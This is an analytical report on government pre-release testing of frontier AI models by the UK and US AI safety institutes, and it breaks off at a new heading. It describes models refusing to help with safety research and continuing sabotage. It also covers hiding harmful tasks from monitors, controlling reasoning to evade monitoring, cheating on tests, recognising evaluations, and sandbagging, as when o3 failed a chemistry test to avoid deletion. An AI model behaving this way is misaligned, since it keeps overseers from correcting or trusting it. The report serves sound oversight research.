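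Much of UK AISI's later work has concerned sabotage of AI safety research. In November 2025, it described tests in which a model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to undermine the company's work, for instance by weakening safety measures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage by four models, but found that Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on similar tests of pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

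The refusals were less common with Mythos 5. It never refused outright, and it refused part of the work in 7.2% of cases, compared with 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic now runs its own test for this problem, but doesn't credit the institute with prompting it.

Mythos 5 didn't start any sabotage on its own in the British tests. The institute also gave it records in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging the research. It actively continued in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The institute was unsure how much this matters, because a model in normal use may never face that situation. Anthropic's audit had found a similar weakness. Mythos 5 was more likely than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to behave badly after the auditor inserted harmful responses attributed to the model.

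The institute had made its scenarios more realistic since 2025, partly by using non-public data from Anthropic about the model's output. Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test when it started the research from scratch, and did so only 1.3% of the time when the records showed sabotage already under way. But when given pairs of real and imitation records, it identified the real one 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview and 50% for random guessing. A model that doesn't mention a test may therefore still be able to recognise one.

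### How well Mythos 5 can be monitored

The same system card includes the UK institute's own account of a separate test, which measured how easily people or other models could catch Mythos 5 misbehaving. In one part, Mythos 5 had an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, while a second model monitored its actions. Against a weak monitor, Mythos 5 completed the harmful task more than 60% of the time. Shown a harmful run and an innocent one, that monitor would rate the harmful run as more suspicious less than 60% of the time, little better than guessing. A stronger monitor did much better but still missed some cases.

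The institute also tested how well the model could control its written reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words on request. A model that can do this might be able to hide a plan from a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mythos 5 followed such instructions 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for Mythos Preview. Overall, the institute concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models.

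Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but judged it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. On two of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 was worse than Mythos Preview at completing hidden tasks unnoticed. Anthropic thinks different tasks and monitors explain the disagreement, and the institute had cautioned that its set-up didn't match Anthropic's actual monitoring. The institute's own results were also mixed, since Mythos Preview controlled its reasoning better than Mythos 5 did.

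The institute clearly changed one of Anthropic's findings. It had told Anthropic that the usual prompt for testing control over reasoning could understate a model's ability, and it supplied a better one. The new prompt raised Mythos 5's score more than that of any other model Anthropic tested. Without it, Anthropic would have published a much more reassuring score.

Testing before release still missed some serious behaviour. In late July 2026, the UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5, without its safety filters, was among the models involved. The institute's earlier sabotage tests had covered only safety research, so they couldn't have predicted these actions. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including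 one with Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe.

### Which findings companies choose to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to publish in September 2025, and nearly all the cases they described end with a fix. Both companies benefit from being seen to work well with governments. Neither reported how many tests found nothing or how many weaknesses remained unfixed, and Anthropic didn't report how many weaknesses the institutes had found. The UK institute's post on the same day added little and referred readers to the companies for details.

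This selection makes it impossible to tell how often government tests find something useful. OpenAI's count of more than a dozen reports doesn't help much, because the reports could range from trivial to serious. Anthropic has pointed out that there is still no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

Selective publication doesn't change the fact that the US institute found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. This shows that a government tester can find things a capable developer doesn't. But the omissions could bias the record in either direction. Leaving out tests that found nothing makes government testing look more productive than it is, and leaving out weaknesses that a company hasn't fixed makes it look less productive.

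The published findings also include some that a company would have had little reason to advertise. The institutes themselves published the high jailbreak rates for Sonnet in 2024. Anthropic reported the UK institute's quick success against Fable 5 and its conclusion that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor, though Anthropic disputed part of that conclusion. These findings are better evidence than the September 2025 accounts because they were worth reporting even without a successful fix.

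Companies can still prevent an unwelcome finding by withholding a model from testers. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic didn't give the UK institute the model in September 2026, the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Similar American organisations did get access. The UK institute, which had raised concerns about monitoring Mythos 5 in June, therefore couldn't check before release whether Mythos 5.1 was easier to monitor.

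## What a government test needs in order to check a developer's claim

Even when a developer shares its model, a government test can fail to check the developer's claims. The testers may get a different version of the model, or too little time with it. They may depend on people who prefer a particular result, or they may reach a sound result but have to keep it secret.

### Which version of o1

In December 2024, OpenAI rated o1 low risk for hacking and autonomy, and medium risk for chemical and biological threats. The joint test covered similar subjects, but it may not be a check on those ratings because OpenAI and its outside testers had different versions of the model. Some versions were checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training.

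| Tester | Version of o1 | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Near-final with safety training, plus versions without it | Followed instructions less well than o1-preview |
| The two institutes | Early version without all the planned protections | Trouble calling tools and formatting output |
| METR | Earlier checkpoint | METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training |
| Apollo Research | Not stated | Apollo couldn't read the model's hidden reasoning |
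| Other outside red teamers | Several snapshots from October to early December | The model changed during the testing |

US AISI and UK AISI make no claims in their report about any version of o1 other than the one they tested. OpenAI warns in its card that the released model's exact scores might differ from those of the near-final one. So, strictly speaking, neither the institutes nor OpenAI published hacking scores for the released model.

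*The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, argued that OpenAI had published safety tests of a weaker model than the one it released. In several of OpenAI's own tests, o1 did worse than o1-preview, which is odd for a successor. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said in informal posts online that the company had run the risk tests on an earlier checkpoint that didn't follow instructions as well. The released o1, roon wrote, was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". On 11 December, thezvi asked OpenAI which parts of the system card described the released model, and had no substantive answer two days later.

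roon also offered a defence. Models were arriving so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and the tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous rather than to show off what it could do. The second point works against OpenAI. A company that tests a weak version for an advertisement only undersells its product, but a company that does so for a safety certificate may certify something it hasn't tested.

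thezvi goes too far in one respect, since OpenAI did disclose that the model was near-final. But that phrase gives readers no idea how large the difference was, and roon's explanation implies that it was large enough to affect the scores. thezvi also assumed that METR had the finished o1 and that this explained METR's more impressive result. According to OpenAI, METR had an earlier checkpoint too. METR's work on the scaffold may therefore have mattered more than the version.

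How much a mismatch between the tested and released versions matters depends on the result. If an early version can already do something dangerous, the finished model very probably can too. If the early version fails, the finished one may still succeed, so the failure is weak support for a low rating. Most of the important results for o1 were failures. In safeguard tests, a successful attack is the weaker evidence, because the developer may add protections that stop it before release. A capability test should therefore ideally use the final model with its protections off, and a safeguard test should use the complete product as customers will use it.

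OpenAI came closer to this with o3. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, the company said it had given outside testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The two government institutes were among those testers. The US institute tested o3's cyber and biological abilities, and the UK institute tested the same abilities plus chemistry, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards.

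Readers also need to know which version a tester had. In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI call the model they tested by the released model's name in Anthropic's developer interface, but elsewhere describe it as a pre-deployment version that might differ from later ones. They also give two release dates for it, 10 and 22 October. The first is probably a mistake, but outsiders can't tell whether the institutes tested exactly what Anthropic released. A developer could settle this by giving every version a fixed identifier that both the developer and the tester quote in their reports.

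### How long the testers get, and what they can do

The institutes say only that their time with each model was limited. In that time, staff had to try out the tests on a development set (a group of tasks for finding faults), repair the faults, run the full set of tests and write a report. For o1, they did the repairs and the full run twice.

Testers who tune their scaffold on the same tasks used for scoring can end up with one that works on those tasks and few others. Tuning on a separate development set helps prevent this, but it takes time. o1 made ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, with up to 100 messages per attempt, so one full run could take 40,000 messages. The repeat could take as many again, and testing the other models and subjects would add more.

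The institutes expected real users to discover techniques their tests had missed. They also spent much less than it would have cost to have a person do the tasks, so the models might have done better with a larger budget. The error bars in their report on o1 show how much a score might vary with the choice of tasks, but not how much it might change with a larger budget or a different scaffold, so a small error bar on a rushed test can give readers too much confidence.

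OpenAI tested o1 throughout its training and did a final round before launch. It used models without safety training and, where relevant, trained them further to bring out particular abilities. Further training can achieve things that prompting can't. For example, a developer can train a model until it formats commands correctly, while a tester with only a prompt has to rely on instructions. Further training might have fixed o1's trouble with tools, which the institutes could only work around.

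Even with these advantages, OpenAI called its results a lower bound on the risk. thezvi objected that a decision to release needs an upper bound. No test can strictly provide one, since somebody may always find a better technique. But if a tester has tried hard and the score has stopped rising, they have better reason to think the model is near its limit than a tester who ran out of time.

OpenAI's survey answers give some idea of how much access outside testers had by 2025. The longest continuous access any of them had was more than two weeks but apparently not more than three, since OpenAI didn't choose the next option. They could send more queries than the public, up to a cap, and use models without safety training or filters. OpenAI didn't select the two deeper kinds of access on the list, training the model further and directly accessing its internal workings. Outside testers could therefore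 avoid refusals, but they couldn't repeat OpenAI's own custom training.

xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI also answered the survey. One had commissioned no outside tests of its model. The other reported giving outside testers more than three weeks of access with no cap on queries, but only with the filters off.

More recent tests have sometimes been shorter. The UK institute had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its system card came out, and only a few days to test the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before its release. But testers now often see more of the system, such as the scores that Anthropic's classifiers give each request. This helps them find weaknesses quickly, but it helps less in measuring a model's full ability, which mostly takes repeated attempts and repairs.

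The American government has since asked for more time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners", organisations that get a model early. Thirty days is longer than any period OpenAI reported in the survey. But the order concerns hacking ability, so it doesn't guarantee that much time for testing biological capabilities.

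It is hard to say how many days of testing would be enough, because models in the UK institute's tests on simulated networks kept making progress as their budgets grew, with no sign of levelling off. A fairer standard is that the government's testers put at least as much effort into bringing out an ability as the developer did. To apply it, both sides would have to publish what they tried, and for o1 neither gave enough detail to compare their efforts.

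### Dependence on the companies

Both institutes began testing by agreement with the companies, the UK institute slightly earlier. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports that when the US institute signed with the two companies in August 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that the UK institute had already tested the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The UK institute still calls its work with both companies voluntary.

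A company that can end the arrangement has some power over testers who want to see its next model. It may also control what they publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers may publish freely on models already in use, but that results from before release are covered by a confidentiality agreement or need its approval. OpenAI shares its planned summaries with the testers but makes the final decision about what goes into its system cards. These answers cover both private testers and the two institutes, and the institutes' agreements may have different terms.

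The survey also covered whether companies keep records of what testers type. OpenAI offers not to keep them if testers request this and it is technically possible, but says it isn't possible for some new products. A developer with a record of a government's private test questions could, in principle, train a later model on them, so the government would have to write new ones to be sure of its results.

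The UK institute reported unwelcome findings about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic published them, which suggests that dependence on the companies hasn't silenced the institute. But outsiders see only published findings, so they can't tell whether testers have softened or dropped others.

A company also doesn't have to act on what it learns. According to Transformer's July 2026 analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to the US institute. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer judges that it has more influence within its government.

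### Dependence on politicians

Political control became a larger concern in the United States in 2026. In April, the White House removed the US institute's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed the move partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Later that month, the department removed the description of the agreements from its website without explanation.

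In June, the department used export controls to block Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The US institute seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the test had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among advisers and cabinet members. The same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

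The White House disputes that this amounts to control over releases. One of its officials told CNBC that companies take part by choice and don't need the government's approval to release models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The June order also rules out turning the process into a licensing regime. But a company that has just seen the government block a rival's model has a strong reason to take part.

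Control over the US institute has also moved towards the White House. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that the commerce secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the institute. That invitation would have come around the time of Burns's removal.

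In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the White House had recently asked institute officials to report informally to one of its offices. The AP cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

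The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership. It didn't address whether the institute's staff can report a finding that the White House dislikes.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed one of the institute's results, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing. In 2024 they could compare the institute's scores on public question sets with their own, which protected the work whatever the motives of those in charge. Without published results, the institute's independence depends much more on who supervises it.

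The UK institute has political ties too. It belongs to a government department, its chief technology officer Jade Leung also advises the prime minister, and in September 2025 a former official of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director. Transformer counts these links as strengths because they help the institute get heard. They are a risk mainly when the government has an interest in a test's result. The American government currently has at least two such interests, because it is in a dispute with one of the companies it tests and wants to show that American models lead the world.

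Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider could catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards first, and that cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities and staff. But the Defense Department would choose them, so the proposal would guard better against technical errors and company influence than against political pressure.

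### Results that arrived after the release

In 2024, both developers received the institutes' initial findings before release. The joint reports were published later, 28 days after Anthropic released Sonnet and 13 days after OpenAI released o1. OpenAI's card came out on launch day and mentions the government tests only to say that it doesn't include them.

For nearly two weeks, anyone deciding whether to trust o1 had OpenAI's account but not the governments'. Readers of Anthropic's addendum were worse off, since it had no scores on catastrophic risks to compare. The developers could still act on what they had learned, which is the most direct way for a test to prevent harm, but the delay kept outsiders from asking about any discrepancy while the release was still news. The institutes could have published a short note on the day of release with the version tested, the subjects covered and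 the main scores, and left the technical report for later.

That was still much faster and fuller than what followed in the United States. Most of the model evaluations after o1 on NIST's list of the institute's publications cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The US institute kept testing American models, but its results rarely became public. Transformer noted in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute.

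On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order. Two sources told Transformer that the testing continued. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

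Since June the institute has still published assessments of two Z.ai models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, as well as guidance on how to run tests. In July it worked with the UK institute, UK AISI, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI's summary was that the model trails the leading American models in hacking. So the halt mainly affects what the public can learn about American models, the ones whose developers' claims a government pre-deployment test could check.

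Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Kratsios and Cairncross on 30 June to let the institute publish again as far as possible. In his letter, which his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argues that open findings help other researchers and the companies themselves. He also notes that, under the order, the NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share the government's assessments with AI developers and researchers. In 2024 the developer always received the initial findings, but now a company may not learn that a government test contradicts its own.

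### A framework that outsiders can't read

The order also called for a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. On 3 August, a White House official announced that the government had finalised the tests but didn't immediately say what they would measure or how officials would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the companies taking part would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

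Some of the secrecy is understandable, because the order calls for classified tests of hacking ability and a good test might use real weaknesses in systems the government depends on. But the framework presumably also covers who takes part, how long the government keeps a model, who makes the decision and whether a company can challenge it. Publishing those rules wouldn't obviously help an attacker.

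Secrecy may also discourage companies from volunteering. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes industry concern that firms outside the briefings might not agree to a review they knew so little about. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the briefings went to large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But a smaller company with a powerful model could most need an outside test.

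One argument for keeping a capability threshold secret is that a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it. This argument supports hiding the test questions, but it is a weaker reason to hide the framework, because the White House is showing the framework's details to the companies that could exploit them. Outsiders don't have the information they would need to notice if a company did.

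### Who tests first

For a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, the US government also limited what its British partner could test. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until after a US review. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter reason, which is that the developers are "American companies".

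The next day, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the UK institute. The first model was presumably Mythos 5.1. If Politico is right, the second refusal came at the request of the US government. The published reports don't establish whether that request also explains the first refusal.

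On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give Britain early access. According to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, the earlier request was that companies not share models with the UK institute before release. Politico had described a milder demand, that companies wait for the US review. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented on either report, so the exact terms remain unclear.

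There is a reasonable case for the US to test first, because if a model can break into government networks, the country where it was built has an interest in fixing those networks before more people have copies or access. The British hacking test in which AI agents acted against real people also showed that testing itself can cause harm. But the order of testing affects what the public learns. If the US review takes up most of the time before release and its results stay secret, the UK institute, which does publish, has only the remaining time to test. A delay meant to protect security can then leave the developer's own card as the only public account on release day.

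### How much the institutes could safely publish

The joint report on Sonnet shows how testers can publish a sensitive result without publishing the dangerous details. The UK institute reported the success rates of its main jailbreak, which showed that the safeguards were weak against a publicly known method, but it called the method only "Known Attack #1".

Different parts of a test carry different risks:

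| Information | Main risk of publishing it | What testers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and its faults | Little | The institutes published both for o1 |
| Score compared with other models | Shows attackers which model is most useful | The institutes published this for Sonnet and o1 |
| Success rate of a jailbreak | Shows attackers that a weakness exists | The UK institute published the rate but not the technique |
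| Private tasks and detailed transcripts | May help someone cause harm, and lets developers train on the answers | The UK institute kept its private hacking tasks secret |
| Scores without the models' names | Little, but readers can't check a particular developer's claim | The UK institute did this for biology in 2025 |

The UK and US governments handle the results of hacking tests differently, which allows a rough comparison of their policies. The UK institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026 and a finding on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI's system card. In December it added that GPT-6 Astra and its successor could break into a well-secured simulated network. The US government puts similar results about similar models under a classified process. But it published the joint findings on Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to let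 anyone download the model, which suggests that it does not consider scores alone too dangerous to publish.

The British practice doesn't prove that publication is harmless, because an attacker who picked a model after reading a test report would be unlikely to say so. But developers already advertise their models' hacking scores, so attackers learn less from a government score than they would if the subject were secret. Publication also helps defenders, as when the National Cyber Security Centre issued a warning after the December result, while a classified score can help only the agencies that see it.

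The case for secrecy is stronger in biology. A public account of which steps a model helps with could point someone towards a workable plan, and defences against a pathogen take much longer to build than a software patch. Even so, the UK institute could say more than it did in 2024, when it withheld everything. It could state which version it tested, for how long, and whether its findings agreed with the developer's rating. A disagreement would be sensitive, since it would suggest the model was more useful to an attacker than its developer had thought. But the institute could wait to announce it until the developer had strengthened the safeguards, as happened with many of the weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in September 2025.

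## How much a second test adds

A second test of the same model can reduce random error in the score, lower the chance that a dangerous ability is missed by everyone, and check the work of a tester with a stake in the result. A test that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another. For example, a government that reruns a developer's test exactly can expose a false score, but it will still miss any ability that the test was too weak to bring out the first time.

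### Random error

In the US institute's hacking test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 Cybench tasks, or 45%. US AISI and UK AISI give this score a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is roughly how much it would typically vary with a different sample of similar tasks. Each task counts as either solved or unsolved, so their method reduces to a simple formula, where p is the share of tasks solved and N is the number of tasks:

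standard error = √(p(1 − p) / (N − 1)) = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.0797

o1-preview solved 14 tasks, or 35%, with a standard error of 7.6 points. If the two models had faced separate sets of tasks, the 10-point gap between them would have had a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily have been luck. But they faced the same tasks, which allows a fairer comparison. o1 solved every task that o1-preview solved, plus four more. On the other 36, both models succeeded or both failed, so those tasks don't help to separate them.

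A sign test treats the four remaining tasks like coin tosses. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any given task, and the chance of the same model winning all four would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they rule out luck. To meet that threshold, o1 would have needed to win six such tasks and lose none, which gives 0.031.

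Running the same 40 tasks again would barely have reduced the uncertainty. o1 solved 13 of them on all ten attempts and 22 on none, so a rerun would mostly change the results on the other five, each of which it solved on one to four attempts. If those rates are accurate, o1's score would typically change by about 2 points between runs. Sonnet's score changed by 2.5 points between the institute's two tests.

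Nearly all of the 8-point standard error therefore comes from which tasks happen to be in Cybench. Averaging o1's score with that of a rerun would lower the error only from 8.0 to about 7.9 points, while adding 40 new tasks of the same kind would lower it to about 5.6.

The same reasoning applies to any two equally precise tests. If each has a variance (the square of the standard error) of σ², and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

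variance of the average = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

The correlation ρ is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. Averaging two tests would reduce o1's standard error of 8 points to 5.6 if ρ is 0 and to 6.9 if ρ is 0.5, but would not change it if ρ is 1. Averaging cancels errors only when they go in different directions, so any error the tests share remains. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of tests would leave a standard error of 5.6 points, the same as two tests with unrelated errors.

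Averaging also makes sense only if errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and poor elicitation only lowers it. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks with a developer's scaffold and 60% with a government's. The average, 40%, would understate the model's ability, because anyone who builds the better scaffold can get 60%. For dangerous abilities, a second test is often most useful as another chance to find what the first one missed.

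### The chance that both testers miss an ability

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two testers would miss a dangerous ability 30% of the time. The chance that both miss it is 0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. This chance rises from 9% when ρ is 0 to 30% when ρ is 1.

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss | Share of the first tester's misses that the second catches |
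|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | None |

At a correlation of 0.5, one tester who halved their miss rate to 15% would do better than two ordinary testers together. But the real correlation is hard to measure, because that would take many models whose true abilities came to light after both testers had finished, and few such cases are public. Safety engineers have faced a similar problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low.

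A second tester also brings more false alarms. If each tester wrongly reports a dangerous ability 5% of the time, and either report is enough to delay a release, two independent testers will cause a false alarm almost 10% of the time.

Models that cheat on tests can cause such false alarms. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's 475 test runs and 14.1% of GPT-5.4's. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says staff read transcripts by hand and that, as far as the institute knows, undetected cheating did not inflate its published results. Asking the models about their cheating wasn't a reliable check, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so two testers can overestimate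 a model for the same reason.

### Separate teams that made the same mistakes

Teams that work separately can still make correlated errors. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

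In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

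Six of the versions never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of those.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher is unlikely to explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

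The programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the tenfold figure may not apply elsewhere. Some supporters of the method criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. The original study concluded only that extra versions may still help, but by less than the assumption of independence implies.

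The testers of o1 had more in common than the students did. The two institutes worked together on their methods and received the same faulty early version. Both used similar, simple scaffolds, and the UK institute tried only one type for its hacking tests. OpenAI and the US institute both used ProtocolQA, so any mistake in its questions could have affected both. In METR's tests, o1 looked weaker than Sonnet until METR improved its own simple scaffold, so testers with this much in common could easily agree on the wrong answer.

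Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways backup systems could fail together and change the designs to make that less likely, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. A second tester of an AI model could do the same by finding out what the first one tried, then using a different scaffold or different tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers can choose different tasks and scaffolds, but they still test the same model. The model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves differently, as Sonnet 4.5 may have done, every tester could get the same misleading result and take their agreement as confirmation.

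Recent models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked them to tell the two apart. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The tests included Cybench. Claude Opus 4.6 classed at least 95% of the Cybench records as tests with one wording of the question, but only 60% with another.

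Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. Evaluation awareness also appears when nobody asks the model whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance.

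Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, though models on their best behaviour would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

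*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after one line told it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The Fable 5.2 result seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that the purpose of a test matters more than the mere fact of a test, but it may fit that finding because the line also hinted at what the benchmark was for. The author calls the work very tentative, and this part of it covers only one environment.

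Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that the problem is growing. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, the company found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

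Most of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. Tests of dangerous abilities are probably less affected, because a model usually has no obvious reason to fail a hacking task on purpose, but it can happen if the test supplies one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that included a note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. Because the researchers had planted the note, the result shows that a model can hide an ability, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

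Anthropic looked for such behaviour, called sandbagging, in its dangerous capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. In passages quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that another model graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and that staff reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also warns that subtle sandbagging which the model never puts into words "could easily go undetected".

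A second tester can also end up with nothing to report when a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research. Withholding a verdict was better than issuing a misleading one, but it left Anthropic as the only source for what Apollo would have checked.

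Making tests more realistic only partly prevents models from recognizing them. After UK AISI made its scaffold more realistic, models could no longer reliably tell ordinary tasks run inside it from real use. When asked, they could still reliably identify the alignment tests, because the tasks themselves were recognizable as tests. A hacking exercise with a hidden flag has the same weakness, since real systems rarely contain such flags.

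A tester with access to the model's internal workings has more options. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need this kind of access, at least for studying deception and loss of control. A government that lacks this access can add many more tests without much reducing the chance that a model misleads them all.

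### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

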